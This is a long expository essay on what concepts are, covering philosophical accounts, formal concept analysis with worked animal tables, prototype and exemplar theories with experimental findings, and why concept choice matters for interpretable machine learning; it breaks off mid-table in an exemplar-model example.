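# What a concept is: philosophical and formal accounts, and the choice of concepts in interpretable machine learning

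## The question and what an answer must explain

A concept is whatever a thinker uses to think of things as belonging to a kind. Someone who looks at a sparrow on a fence and thinks "that's a bird" uses the concept of a bird, and she uses it again when she thinks that birds lay eggs or wonders whether a penguin is one. Thoughts are built from concepts, and psychologists appeal to concepts to explain sorting, inference, memory, learning and decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), this much is relatively uncontroversial, but philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what sort of thing a concept is and what internal structure, if any, it has.

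The philosophical argument goes back to Plato, in whose dialogues Socrates asks for definitions of courage and friendship and does not get them. Psychologists have studied the question experimentally for about half a century. Computer scientists took it up because they build systems that have to sort the world into kinds, and somebody has to decide which kinds to use or find out which ones a system already uses.

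### Words, categories, extensions and intensions

Writers often put the name of a concept in capitals, so that BIRD is the concept and "bird" is the English word for it. Different words can express the same concept, as "bird" and the German "Vogel" do, and one word can express two concepts, as "crane" does for a long-legged bird and a machine on a building site. Some concepts may have no word. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science allows for this, and Margolis and Laurence (2007), in *The Ontology of Concepts*, point to the large body of evidence that infants and animals think without language.

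The category is the group of things that a concept picks out. For the concept BIRD, it is all birds, including sparrows and ostriches. Logicians treat this group as a set and call it the concept's extension. Two sets with the same members are the same set, but two different concepts can have the same extension. The philosopher George Bealer gives the example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" (Bealer, in *Intensional entities*), which are different concepts that apply to exactly the same animals (they are co-extensive). BIRD and FEATHERED ANIMAL also share an extension among living animals, because all birds have feathers and no other living animals do. They are still different concepts, since a child could be surprised to hear that only birds have feathers but not that only birds are birds.

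The concepts in such cases differ in their intension, the conditions or description by which a concept picks out its extension. In 1662, the French logicians of Port-Royal already counted three lines and three angles as part of the idea of a triangle. Traditional logicians added that the more conditions the intension contains, the fewer things are in the extension. For example, adding "flightless" to "bird" excludes most birds.

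Rudolf Carnap defined intensions mathematically in 1947. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* sets out his definition, in which a concept's intension is a function from each complete description of a way the world might be to the set of things the concept would then apply to. "Human" and "featherless biped" have the same extension as things stand, but their intensions differ because in some other possible state of the world there are featherless bipeds that are not human. BIRD and FEATHERED ANIMAL also have different intensions, and the actual past is enough to show this, since some dinosaurs that were not birds had feathers.

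Even this is too coarse for some purposes. In every possible state of the world, every triangle with equal sides has equal angles, so "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" get the same function. But Glock (2009), in *Concepts*, observes that people ordinarily count them as two concepts. This makes sense, because a pupil can understand both phrases and still need a proof that they apply to the same triangles.

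A further distinction, between what stands for a category in thought and the information a person has about that category, causes more trouble than these because psychologists and philosophers have often used the word "concept" for different sides of it. A person has a lot of information about birds, such as that most of them fly, what a robin looks like and how chicken tastes. Someone planning to hunt birds recalls a different part of this information from someone planning to keep them as pets. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reserves "concept" for the thing that stands for birds in both people's thinking and uses "conception" for the information. This usage is sensible but not neutral, because several theories that psychologists have proposed amount to saying that some favoured part of the information *is* the concept.

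### What sort of thing a concept is

Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations. On this view, BIRD is a symbol in the thinker's head, presumably a state of the brain, that stands for birds much as a written word does and combines with other symbols to form whole thoughts. The main argument is that people can think indefinitely many new thoughts with a finite brain. Margolis and Laurence borrow a calculation from the psychologist George Miller. If a speaker has, on average, only ten words to choose from at each step of a twenty-word sentence, people can understand 10^20 such sentences, about a billion times the number of neurons in a brain. Nobody stores those thoughts one by one. A modest stock of reusable parts, with rules for combining them, would explain how people can think so many. It would also begin to explain how a physical organ can reason, since a computer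 is also a physical device, and it processes symbols in ways that are consistent with their meanings.

The standing objection to the view that concepts are mental particulars, or individual items in people's heads, comes from Gottlob Frege, the German logician who founded much of modern philosophy of language. Two people can have the same concept, but nothing in one person's head is also in another's. Defenders of representations answer by distinguishing a type from its tokens. If two people each write down "bird", there are two inscriptions (tokens) of one word (the type), and in the same way two heads can hold two tokens of one type of mental symbol. Glock replies that this answer concedes the objection, because what the two people share is then the type, which is abstract, and so the concept is not the particular item in either head. Glock's point looks correct against the literal claim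 that concepts are mental particulars, on which the American philosopher Jerry Fodor insisted. It is less of a problem for the research that goes with that claim, since a psychologist can grant that the type is abstract and still study the tokens, as a linguist does with words.

Other philosophers, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, hold that a concept is an ability. To have the concept BIRD is to be able to tell birds from other things and draw suitable conclusions about them. They take this view mostly because they distrust inner symbols. If the word "bird" gets its meaning from a symbol in the head, something must give that symbol its meaning, and appealing to another symbol would only raise the same question again. They argue that it is better to explain the word's meaning directly, by what people can do with the word. Margolis and Laurence answer that inner symbols might get their meaning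 in a way that words cannot. Seeing a bird seldom makes people say "that's a bird", but it may well make them think it, so a causal link to birds could explain the thought's meaning even though it could not explain the word's. The ability view also has difficulty explaining Miller's number, because it is hard to say how a few separate abilities add up to the power to think endless new thoughts unless something with parts underlies them.

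The remaining answer is that concepts are abstract objects outside the head. Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to the same man, but someone can learn something from being told that Orwell is Blair and not from being told that Orwell is Orwell. On this view, concepts are senses. The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke developed a test on which two concepts are distinct if swapping one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. The test correctly counts BIRD and FEATHERED ANIMAL as distinct. The view also explains how people can share a concept, because two people can grasp the same sense just as they can both think about the number seven.

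The difficulty is explaining how a brain can grasp a sense, since senses have no causes or effects. Fodor also asked why, if a sense exists outside the mind like any other object, a person couldn't think of it in several ways, which would bring back the original problem. Stainton and Viger (2000) defend Frege by saying that to grasp a sense is to understand an expression for it, and that understanding an expression is a capacity to use it correctly. This may well work, but it draws heavily on the ability view. Peacocke's test has awkward cases too. *Unpacking a dog*, Fodor's review of Peacocke's book, describes a man who blew himself up because he did not know that "flammable" and "inflammable" mean the same. He would have found this very informative, yet most people would say that the two words express one concept.

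One could combine these views by holding that concepts are mental representations and classifying them by the senses they express. Margolis and Laurence find this position coherent but reject it because it relies on senses. Giving each party its own word, "concept-1" for representations, "concept-2" for abilities and so on, would not settle the dispute. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, the same move could be used to dismiss any dispute as verbal, including the one between evolutionary biologists and creationists about what human beings are, and the parties would still disagree about what best explains the facts. But much of the inquiry can proceed without an answer. Whether BIRD is a symbol, an ability or a sense, one can ask if it has parts and what they are.

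### The jobs a theory has to do

Fodor laid down five conditions that any theory of concepts must meet. In Stainton and Viger's summary, concepts must be mental particulars, have things that fall under them, combine into thoughts, be in many cases learned, and be things that people can share. The first of these is an answer to the question and not a test of answers, so a fair list leaves it out. What Fodor's list lacks is any demand to explain how people actually sort things, which is where most of the psychological evidence lies. With that exchange made, there are five jobs:

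- To explain sorting. People put robins among the birds faster than they do penguins or ostriches, and they more often wrongly leave the penguins and ostriches out. A theory should lead one to expect this.
- To explain combination. Someone who has BIRD and also has ANGRY can think of an angry bird at once, without lessons, and can go on to think that no angry bird ever frightened a cat.
- To explain learning. Children acquire concepts that they did not have before. If all they ever did was to rearrange concepts already in stock, it is hard to see how they could come to think anything really new.
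- To explain how concepts reach things in the world. BIRD applies to birds that nobody has seen, and it does not apply to the bat that someone at dusk takes for a bird. So a concept's extension can't simply be whatever people happen to sort under it.
- To explain sharing. An ornithologist and a four-year-old who disagree about whether penguins are birds need a concept in common, or they are not disagreeing about anything.

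The jobs conflict. The more of a person's information about birds a theory includes in the concept BIRD, the better it can predict how that person sorts things, but the less likely it is that anyone else has the same concept. Researchers once hoped that a definition would both guide sorting and determine what a concept applies to. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats that hope as having failed, and treats how people sort things and what a concept applies to as separate questions.

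A theory should also be judged by the jobs it was meant to do. Khalidi (2023), in *Concepts*, separates questions about what kind of entity a concept is, what gives it its content, how people acquire it, what it takes to have it, and what happens when it becomes active in someone's mind, and argues that research programmes are sometimes at cross purposes because they work on different questions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* also warns that none of the main theories aims to cover everything. That a theory doesn't address one of the jobs is therefore a weak objection to it. A much stronger objection is that the theory makes one of the jobs impossible. Critics say this of the view that concepts are abstract, because they think no brain could grasp such concepts.

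### Why the question arises for machines

Knowledge representation is the branch of computer science concerned with storing facts so that a program can draw conclusions from them. A database of wildlife sightings needs a fixed set of concepts before anyone enters a sighting, and so does an expert system, a program that applies rules obtained from human specialists. A volunteer can judge for herself whether a farmyard hen counts as a bird, but a program has only the concepts its designers gave it. If two charities later pool their records and only one counted poultry, the columns headed "bird" will have different extensions.

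A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Nobody writes its rules by hand. Instead, training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, example by example, until most of its answers are right. A network that identifies bird species in photographs computes long lists of unlabeled numbers, called activations, on the way from the pixels to its answer. Knowing that the 212th number was high doesn't explain the answer, but knowing that the photograph scored high for "hooked beak" might, provided that the score tracks beaks and not, for instance, the bare branches on which hawks tend to sit in the training photographs. An interpretable model is a trained system whose workings a person can follow, and following them in terms like "beak" and "wing" requires concepts. Engineers can choose these beforehand and make the system compute its answer from them,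 as in concept bottleneck models, or researchers can search the activations of a trained network for patterns that deserve a name.

### The answers on offer

The oldest view is that BIRD is a definition, a list of conditions that every bird meets and nothing else does. Its formal descendant starts from a table of things and their attributes, and counts as a concept any pairing of a set of things with a set of attributes in which each exactly determines the other. Prototype theorists take BIRD to be a weighted summary of what birds are usually like, and exemplar theorists take it to be a collection of remembered birds. The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors makes it a region in a geometric space whose dimensions are qualities such as size and colour. Others hold that BIRD is what it is because of its place in a person's theory of living things. Another possibility is that it is whatever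 stays the same while appearances and points of view change. Atomists such as Fodor say that it is an unstructured symbol that means birds because of how it is connected to them. Wittgenstein's followers say that it is an ability. Pluralists think that several of these accounts are right about different things, while eliminativists conclude from the same variety that psychology should drop the word "concept". In 2005 the computer scientist Joseph Goguen tried to unify the formal accounts by defining a concept as a pairing of descriptions with the things they describe, in which each side determines the other.

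## Concepts as definitions, and their formal version in tables of things and attributes

On the classical theory, most concepts are definitions. A concept such as SQUARE consists of simpler concepts, each of which gives a condition. The conditions must be individually necessary (every square meets each one) and jointly sufficient (anything that meets them all is a square). Having four sides, equal sides and equal angles satisfies both requirements. Philosophers test proposed definitions by looking for counterexamples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* gives two examples of definitions that fail: "four-sided, closed plane figure" is too broad because it includes rectangles that are not squares, and a correct definition with "red" added is too narrow because it excludes blue squares. The counterexample need not actually exist, since the definition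 has to fit every possible square.

The theory lasted from Plato to the middle of the twentieth century because one structure, the definition, explains most of what a theory of concepts has to explain. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) explains that people learn a concept by putting its parts together. The psychologist Eve Clark, for instance, proposed in 1973 that children first take "brother" to mean a male who is not an adult, and later drop the restriction on age and add that a brother is somebody's sibling. People sort objects by checking them against the concept's parts. They can infer "Smith is a man" from "Smith is a bachelor" without surveying bachelors, because MAN is part of BACHELOR. Concepts combine by adding their conditions together, so an angry bird is whatever meets the conditions for being angry and for being a bird. A concept refers to whatever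 satisfies its definition, even if people sort things differently.

The definitional account needs some undefined concepts to start from. Locke and other empiricists took these to be sensory. But Locke's definition of a lie uses the concepts of speakers and affirmation, which seem no closer to the senses than the concept of a lie. Many later defenders of the theory gave up the sensory requirement.

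### Formal concept analysis

The mathematician Rudolf Wille gave this picture an exact form in 1982. Wille was trying to make lattice theory, a branch of algebra, useful to people outside it, and the connections with philosophy became clear to him only more than a decade later. Wille (2005), in *Formal Concept Analysis as Mathematical Theory of Concepts and Concept Hierarchies*, starts from a table with a row for each thing, a column for each attribute, and a cross wherever the thing has the attribute. Four animals are enough to show how it works:

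| | has feathers | flies | lays eggs | swims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | × | × | × | |
| penguin | × | | × | × |
| bat | | × | | |
| trout | | | × | × |

Two operators connect the things in the table to its attributes. For a set X of things, X′ is the set of attributes that every thing in X has. For a set Y of attributes, Y′ is the set of things that have every attribute in Y. For example, {robin, penguin}′ = {has feathers, lays eggs}, and {has feathers, lays eggs}′ = {robin, penguin}. A formal concept is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A, so these two sets form one. Wille calls A the extent and B the intent.

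For most groups, going to their shared attributes and back to everything that has those attributes gives a larger group. The robin and the trout share only "lays eggs", and the things that lay eggs are the robin, the trout and the penguin. The result of this round trip, X″, is the closure of X. Two facts show that a second round trip adds nothing. Enlarging a set never adds to what the operator returns, because a larger group of animals has no additional attributes in common, and a round trip never loses anything, so Z ⊆ Z″. Applying the operator to both sides gives Z‴ ⊆ Z′, while a round trip that starts from Z′ gives Z′ ⊆ Z‴. Hence Z‴ = Z′, so (X″, X′) is a formal concept for any group X, and every formal concept arises in this way.

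To find them all by hand, one can take each row of the table and then see what the rows have in common. The robin's row and the penguin's row overlap in feathers and eggs, and the robin's and the trout's in eggs alone. The penguin shares with the trout everything that the trout has, and the robin shares with the bat the one thing that the bat has. The bat has nothing in common with the penguin or the trout. Groups of three or four animals give no new overlaps. The empty group counts as having every attribute, since it contains no animal that lacks one. This makes eight formal concepts:

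| Extent | Intent |
|---|---|
| robin, penguin, bat, trout | (none) |
| robin, penguin, trout | lays eggs |
| robin, bat | flies |
| robin, penguin | has feathers, lays eggs |
| penguin, trout | lays eggs, swims |
| robin | has feathers, flies, lays eggs |
| penguin | has feathers, lays eggs, swims |
| (none) | has feathers, flies, lays eggs, swims |

The four animals can form sixteen possible groups, including the empty one, so half of the groups are not extents. No formal concept has the bat alone as its extent, because the robin also has the bat's only attribute.

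One formal concept is below another when its extent is part of the other's, or equivalently when its intent includes the other's. The old rule that more conditions go with fewer things thus becomes a theorem. Any two formal concepts also have a most general concept below them both and a most specific concept above them both, so the collection is a lattice. The extent of the lower concept is the intersection of the two extents. For example, the robin is the only egg-layer in the table that flies, so combining the egg-layers and the flyers gives the robin's concept, whose intent also includes "has feathers" because the robin has feathers. The intent of the upper concept is the intersection of the two intents, and its extent is the closure of the combined extents. Wille proved that this works for any collection of formal concepts, not only for pairs. He also proved that every lattice with this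 property has the same shape as the lattice of some table, so the theory places very little restriction on the shape of a concept hierarchy.

Suppose we add a column for "warm-blooded", with crosses for the robin, the penguin and the bat. The eight existing extents stay the same, but five of the intents gain the new attribute. For example, the intent of the robin and the penguin becomes "has feathers, lays eggs, warm-blooded". The column also adds one formal concept, with the extent "robin, penguin, bat" and the intent "warm-blooded", because no earlier extent contained exactly those three animals. A column for "has a backbone" would have added no formal concept, since all four animals have a backbone.

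The conditions in an intent are individually necessary and jointly sufficient, as the classical theory requires, but only among the things in the table. Every swimmer in this table lays eggs, for example, but that would no longer be true if we added a dolphin. An intent is also longer than a definition needs to be. "Has feathers" is enough to pick out the robin and the penguin, but their intent includes every attribute they share. Joseph Goguen later extended the two operators from tables to any logic. Objections to treating concepts as definitions are older than both versions.

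### Missing definitions

The most familiar objection is that hardly anyone can produce the definitions. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asks the reader to look at board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games and see whether they have anything in common, rather than assume that they must. The card game patience involves no competition, and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Wittgenstein finds a network of overlapping similarities, like the build, eye colour and gait that recur in a family though no single trait belongs to every member.

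The same problem arises in a table with rows for tennis, bridge, patience and the child's ball-throwing, and columns for competing players, cards and a ball. No column has a cross in all four rows, so the closure of the group is every row in the table, including any row for dental appointments. Adding a column headed "is a game" would exclude the dental appointments, but it wouldn't explain what makes something a game.

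Defenders of definitions might reply that every game has at least one of the overlapping similarities, and that this is what games have in common. Wittgenstein answers, "Now you are only playing with words," but a condition of the form "either this or that" can be necessary and sufficient. His better answer is that nobody has fixed the list of similarities. People can draw a boundary around games for a special purpose, but they use the word well enough without one.

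A different reply is that people know the definition but can't put it into words. In section 75, Wittgenstein suggests instead that the explanations someone could give fully express what he knows about games. These would consist of examples and the remark that similar things are games too. They rely heavily on the word "similar", and McGinn, in *Family Resemblance*, complains that Wittgenstein introduces the notion rather casually, with very little explanation.

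The long record of failed attempts to define other concepts is stronger evidence that definitions are lacking than a few pages about games, which can't prove that no definition exists. Philosophers widely accepted that knowledge is justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In a later counterexample, which Laurence and Margolis quote, Henry watches McEnroe beat Connors in what he thinks is the Wimbledon final. He is watching a recording of last year's match, but McEnroe is also winning this year's final at that moment. Henry's belief that McEnroe is the champion is true and justified, but few people would say he knows it.

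Ordinary words are also hard to define. Fodor tried to define the verb "paint" using the noun "paint". Covering something with paint isn't enough, since an exploding paint factory may cover the spectators without painting them. Requiring an agent doesn't rule out someone who accidentally kicks a bucket of paint over his own shoes, so the agent must act intentionally. But Michelangelo intentionally covered a ceiling with paint, and he was painting a picture, not the ceiling. If the agent's main intention must be to cover the surface, then Michelangelo was painting his brush whenever he dipped it in paint, which seems wrong. Laurence and Margolis note that this last example may sound odd for reasons unrelated to the meaning of "paint". Still, even the textbook definition of a bachelor as an unmarried man is in doubt, because it includes the Pope, who doesn't seem to be a bachelor.

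A defender of the theory could reply that science also has unsolved problems, and nobody gives up the scientific method because of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the critics' answer that scientists do come to agree on a good deal, whereas philosophers still disagree about the most basic questions, such as what it is to be free. The defender's reply is stronger if concepts are abstract objects, as Frege thought, because a definition might then exist without anyone having it in mind. But the theory's account of learning and sorting requires people to have the definitions in mind, so it would no longer work for those concepts.

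Studies of how people process words also show little sign of definitions. The psychologist Walter Kintsch had people listen to sentences and respond as soon as they heard a particular speech sound. Earlier work had found that people responded more slowly when the sound came just after a rare word, presumably because the word took more effort. If "convince" means "cause to believe", then the concept CONVINCE contains BELIEVE and something more, so "convince" might be expected to slow people down more than "believe" does. Kintsch found no difference between the two words. The result isn't decisive because, as Laurence and Margolis point out, people might handle a definition as a single chunk, or a definition might consist of inferences that a person is ready to draw rather than parts that become active every time. Definitions can be defended in a similar way against the finding that people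 sort typical cases faster, since someone may use typical looks to spot a bird and still have a definition of what it is to be one.

In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam attacked the classical theory's account of reference, which had seemed to be its strongest part. People once believed, wrongly, that smallpox was a divine punishment or came from bad blood. If their concept had referred to whatever fitted those beliefs, they would have been thinking of something else, and so would not have been wrong about smallpox. So people can apparently have a concept without having conditions that pick out the right things. A classical theorist can exempt the concepts of science and keep the theory for the rest. This looks reasonable to me for much of mathematics and for KILL. If a man sincerely says that he has killed his father and that his father is alive and well, it is more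 likely that he means something unusual by "killed" than that he has made a discovery about killing. But with this exemption, the theory can no longer claim to cover nearly all concepts.

### Cherries and raw meat

The German philosopher Hermann Lotze made a different objection, that the theory gives people too many concepts. If one forms a concept by setting aside the differences between things and keeping what they share, cherries and raw meat yield a concept of red, juicy, edible things, which seems useless. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, answers that the objection doesn't apply to formal concept analysis. The objection assumes a Boolean lattice, in which, roughly speaking, every group of things has its own concept. In a concept lattice, moving up to a more general concept requires taking the closure, which keeps arbitrary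 concepts out.

That is only partly right. Take a table with rows for cherries, raw meat, tomatoes and bricks. Cherries and raw meat share the attributes "red", "juicy" and "edible". Tomatoes have them too, so the closure includes tomatoes, and there is no formal concept of just cherries and raw meat. But there is still a formal concept of red, juicy, edible things, which is the concept Lotze objected to. By Wille's theorem, any two formal concepts have one above them both. Closure requires a concept to include everything in the table that has its attributes, so nobody can pick its members arbitrarily. If the table lists no other red, juicy food, cherries and raw meat form a concept by themselves.

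Lotze wanted more than closure could give. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that thinking differs from a flow of ideas because it adds a ground for connecting them. Presumably there is some biological reason why feathers and egg-laying go together in birds, but no comparable reason why redness and juiciness go together in cherries and meat. In a table, both pairs are just columns of crosses, so preferring one grouping to the other would require a view about which attributes should be used.

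### Hearts, kidneys and triangles

The tables also yield too few concepts. Suppose someone adds columns for two different concepts, "has a heart" and "has kidneys", to the table of animals. All four animals get a cross in both columns, so the attributes shared by every animal with a heart include "has kidneys", and vice versa. The same happens whenever two attributes m and n are co-extensive in the table. If m′ = n′, then m″ = n″, so every intent that contains one attribute contains the other, and no formal concept can separate them.

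One remedy is to allow rows for animals that don't exist. A row for a creature that pumps blood and gets rid of waste without kidneys would separate the columns. This is much like Carnap's use of possible states of the world, and it also fails when two attributes necessarily occur together. Wille gives a table of triangles with eight attributes, in which seven rows cover all the kinds of triangle that those attributes distinguish. "Equilateral" and "equiangular" label the same formal concept, and no row could separate them because no possible triangle has one attribute without the other.

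The informal classical theory avoids this problem because a definition that mentions sides has different parts from one that mentions angles. The formal version loses the distinction because it ties each intent to an extent. This loss is harmless for some purposes, such as Wille's stated aim of supporting communication between people. Someone tidying a database may even find it useful to learn that two columns always agree. But the loss matters a good deal if formal concepts are meant to be the concepts people think with.

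### Where the attributes come from

Formal concept analysis starts from a table that someone has already drawn up. One of Wille's examples covers 22 English words for bodies of water with eight attributes, such as natural, artificial, running and stagnant. Ten of the words, including "river", "brook" and "trickle", have the same attributes because the table has no column for size. Ponds have the same attributes as reservoirs, which fits an artificial garden pond better than a natural pond in a wood. The mathematics is correct in both cases, and an English speaker can see at once what is wrong with the table, but in a specialised field only a specialist could see such a mistake.

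Builders of expert systems met this problem in practice. They arranged what specialists told them in hierarchies much like the classical ones. For example, blood vessels divide into arteries, veins and capillaries, and then further by size and location. Medical vocabularies such as SNOMED CT (the Systematized Nomenclature of Medicine – Clinical Terms) organise anatomy, diseases and treatments in the same way, so that a program can find a record and draw conclusions from it at different levels of generality. But somebody has to decide which attributes are relevant and which things have them, and Otsuka stresses that this takes ingenuity as well as knowledge of the field. Getting that knowledge out of experts, a difficulty Socrates also faced when he questioned them about courage, was one of the main obstacles in early artificial intelligence research. It became known as "Feigenbaum's bottleneck",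 after the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum.

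## Concepts as similarity to typical or remembered cases

People who cannot define a bird can still say that a robin is a better example of one than a penguin. Several theories of concepts build on this ability. According to these theories, a person thinks of something as a bird by finding it similar enough to something she already has in mind, such as a summary of birds (a prototype) or the birds she remembers (exemplars). Otsuka groups prototypes and exemplars with computer programs that represent words as points, because they all rely on similarity.

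Similarity fits Wittgenstein's example of games because things can be grouped by similarity even when no attribute is common to all of them. Otsuka observes that a woman may resemble both her mother's father and her father's mother, though the two grandparents look nothing alike.

### Prototypes and family resemblance

A prototype is a list of a category's usual attributes, each with a weight. To sort a thing, a person adds up the weights of the attributes it has and accepts it if the total passes a threshold. Suppose feathers count 5, laying eggs 2, flying 2 and singing 1, and the threshold for birds is 6. A robin scores 10, a penguin 7 and a bat 2. The penguin passes by only 1 point, which would explain why people hesitate to call it a bird. But a plucked hen that never flies also scores 2, and everyone knows it is still a bird. Prototypes explain how people sort things at a glance better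 than they explain which things a concept applies to.

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed in the early 1970s that people can reliably rate how good an example of a category something is, and that the ratings predict people's performance in other tasks. To explain what makes one example better than another, Rosch and Mervis (1975) proposed in *Family Resemblances* that the most typical members of a category share the most attributes with its other members and the fewest with members of other categories.

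They took 20 items from each of six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. Twenty students listed the attributes of each item, with a minute and a half per item, and 400 students took part in all. Two judges removed attributes that were obviously false and filled in obvious omissions. Each attribute's weight was the number of items in the category that had it, and an item's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights. In each category, ranking the items by this score gave almost the same order as ranking them by typicality, which other students had rated earlier. The correlations ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean identical orders.

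In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in two, none did. The one for fruit was "you eat it", which is also true of bread. Yet when Rosch and Mervis told people about this, most insisted that the members of each category must have a lot in common. Typical members do have a lot in common. Cars, trucks, buses, motorcycles and trains shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical vehicles (horses, blimps, skates, wheelbarrows and elevators) shared two. Someone who thinks of cars and trucks on hearing "vehicle" will easily suppose that the category can be defined by shared attributes.

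Familiarity might seem to explain typicality just as well, since most people see more robins than penguins. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, grants that frequency has some effect but points out that people see rugs as often as tables, and a table is much more typical furniture. Still, a correlation among familiar categories can't show what causes what, so Rosch and Mervis also made up categories of their own. One consisted of these six strings:

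JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF, QBLFS

No letter occurs in all six strings. M and Q occur in five strings each, and J and S in only one each. A string's score is the sum, over its letters, of the number of strings that contain each letter. The six scores are 15, 19, 21, 21, 19 and 15. Students learned to tell such a set from another set with different letters. They saw the letters of each string in scrambled order, which hid the pattern. While learning, they made an average of 2.8 errors on the two middle strings and 5.5 on the two outer ones. After practice they still identified the middle strings faster (in 560 milliseconds against 692), and they rated them as more typical. These differences did not appear when every string in a set had the same score. In a further experiment, strings that shared letters with the rival set were harder to learn and seemed less typical.

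Like Wittgenstein's games, these six strings have nothing in common, so they could not form a formal concept in any larger table. The students still learned them as a category, but they may have done so without forming any summary, since twelve strings are few enough to memorise. Rosch and Mervis offered family resemblance as a description of how categories are structured, not of how people mentally sort items into them.

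### Borderline cases

Being a better example of a bird does not make something more truly a bird. A penguin is a poor example, but it is definitely a bird. To find out whether membership has clear limits, one has to ask about membership directly rather than about how good an example something is.

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 Princeton students whether the first item in each of 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", belonged to the category named by the second. The students repeated the task in a second session, and 24 other students rated the pairs for typicality. The students consistently judged that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not. But they disagreed with each other about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. *Concepts Don’t Work That Way*, an online essay, reports that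 people changed their minds on 22% of the intermediate items and on fewer than 3% of the clear members and clear nonmembers, a difference that carelessness alone would not explain.

McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, which have no clear boundary between members and nonmembers. For some items, though, students may have wavered only because they didn't know the facts. A botanist could tell them whether an olive is a fruit, but no specialist could settle whether bookends are furniture. A defender of definitions might also say that a definition can have vague parts. Even "unmarried man" has borderline cases, because no particular birthday turns a boy into a man. The wavering is therefore evidence against sharp definitions that people know and apply, but it is compatible with vague ones.

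It also fits the prototype theorists' picture of a total that falls close to a threshold. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton went back to the same data to see whether more students accepted the more typical items as members. On the whole they did, and acceptance followed a threshold curve. There were systematic exceptions, and Hampton traced some of them to the typicality ratings, which also reflected how unfamiliar an item was and what else people associated with the category.

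### Good and bad odd numbers

Psychologists used typicality to argue that concepts are not definitions. If the concept BIRD were a definition, every bird would meet it equally well, so no bird would be a better example than another. But people find robins better examples than penguins.

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, applied the same reasoning to concepts that have definitions. They repeated two of Rosch's experiments, using four such concepts (odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures) alongside sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables. Participants rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, and were quicker to confirm that the good examples belonged. In a third experiment, new participants first judged that being an odd number is not a matter of degree, but still rated some odd numbers as better examples than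 others. Adults also report that 400 is a better even number than 798.

An odd number is a whole number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, and 447 meets this condition as well as 3 does. If the argument from typicality were sound, it would prove that ODD NUMBER has no definition. The argument wrongly assumes that if every member meets a definition equally, people will find every member an equally good example. The argument from speed fails in the same way, so neither the ratings nor the reaction times can show that a concept lacks a definition.

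This doesn't show that FRUIT or FURNITURE has a definition, and nobody has been able to find one for either. The lack of common attributes in the students' lists is separate evidence against such definitions, and so is the wavering over whether bookends are furniture. That wavering has no obvious parallel for odd numbers, since someone may call 447 a poor example of an odd number but is unlikely to change her mind about whether it is odd.

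Armstrong and colleagues sketched a theory that separates a concept from the procedure for identifying its instances. A grandmother, for example, is the mother of a parent, but people pick out grandmothers by their grey hair. This theory accounts for the results, but it reduces the prototype to a useful way of spotting members. Something else determines what the concept applies to, and nobody can say what that is for FURNITURE. The researchers were not satisfied with the theory. The difficulty of explaining how prototypes combine (the usual example is "pet fish") had led them to run their experiments, and they went on to argue that lists of attributes are too poor to describe concepts at all.

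### Remembered cases

In 1978 the psychologists Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed that people can sort a new thing without the summary, by comparing it with every case they remember from each category. Two things with the same attributes have a similarity of 1, and each attribute in which they differ multiplies this by some number between 0 and 1. If the number is always 0.2, a remembered case that differs in one attribute counts for 0.2 and one that differs in two counts for 0.04, so five of the second kind count as much as one of the first.

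Medin and Schaffer tested the idea with two small categories of things that vary in four ways, such as size and colour. Writing 1 and 0 for the two values of each attribute, the cases were:

| Category A | Category B |
|---|---|
| 1110 | 1100 |
| 1010 | 0110 |
| 1011 | 0001 |
| 1101 | 0000 |
| 0111 | |

In category A, the usual value of every attribute is 1. The item 1110 has all the typical values that 1010 has, plus one more, so prototype theory predicts that 1110 will be at least as easy to learn, however the attributes are weighted. Exemplar theory, in which items are compared with remembered cases, favours 1010. Two other members of A differ from 1010 in only one attribute, and no member of B does. For 1110, the counts are one other member of A and two members of B. People made fewer errors on 1010, but J. David Smith and John Paul Minda objected in 2000 that much of the evidence for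 exemplar theory came from this one set of nine items. People may have little choice but to memorise the items when categories overlap this much.

Robert Nosofsky extended the theory in the 1980s from attributes that are present or absent to attributes that vary continuously. Each thing becomes a point, with a coordinate for each dimension. The distance between two things i and j is a weighted sum of their differences:

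d(i, j) = w₁|i₁ − j₁| + w₂|i₂ − j₂| + …

Similarity falls exponentially with this distance, and the chance of putting i in category A is A's share of the total similarity:

s(i, j) = e^(−c·d(i, j))

P(A) = (sum of s(i, a) over the cases a of A) ÷ (sum of s(i, k) over the cases k of all categories)

The number c is the sensitivity. When it is high, similarity drops quickly with distance, and only the nearest cases matter. Medin and Schaffer's multiplication is a special case, because multiplying by the same number once for each difference gives an exponential function of the number of differences.

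Suppose items vary along a single line and the sensitivity is 1. Category A has remembered cases at 0 and 10, category B has remembered cases at 6 and 8, and a new item is at 9.5.

| Remembered case | Category | Distance from 9.5 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 9.5 | 0.0001 |
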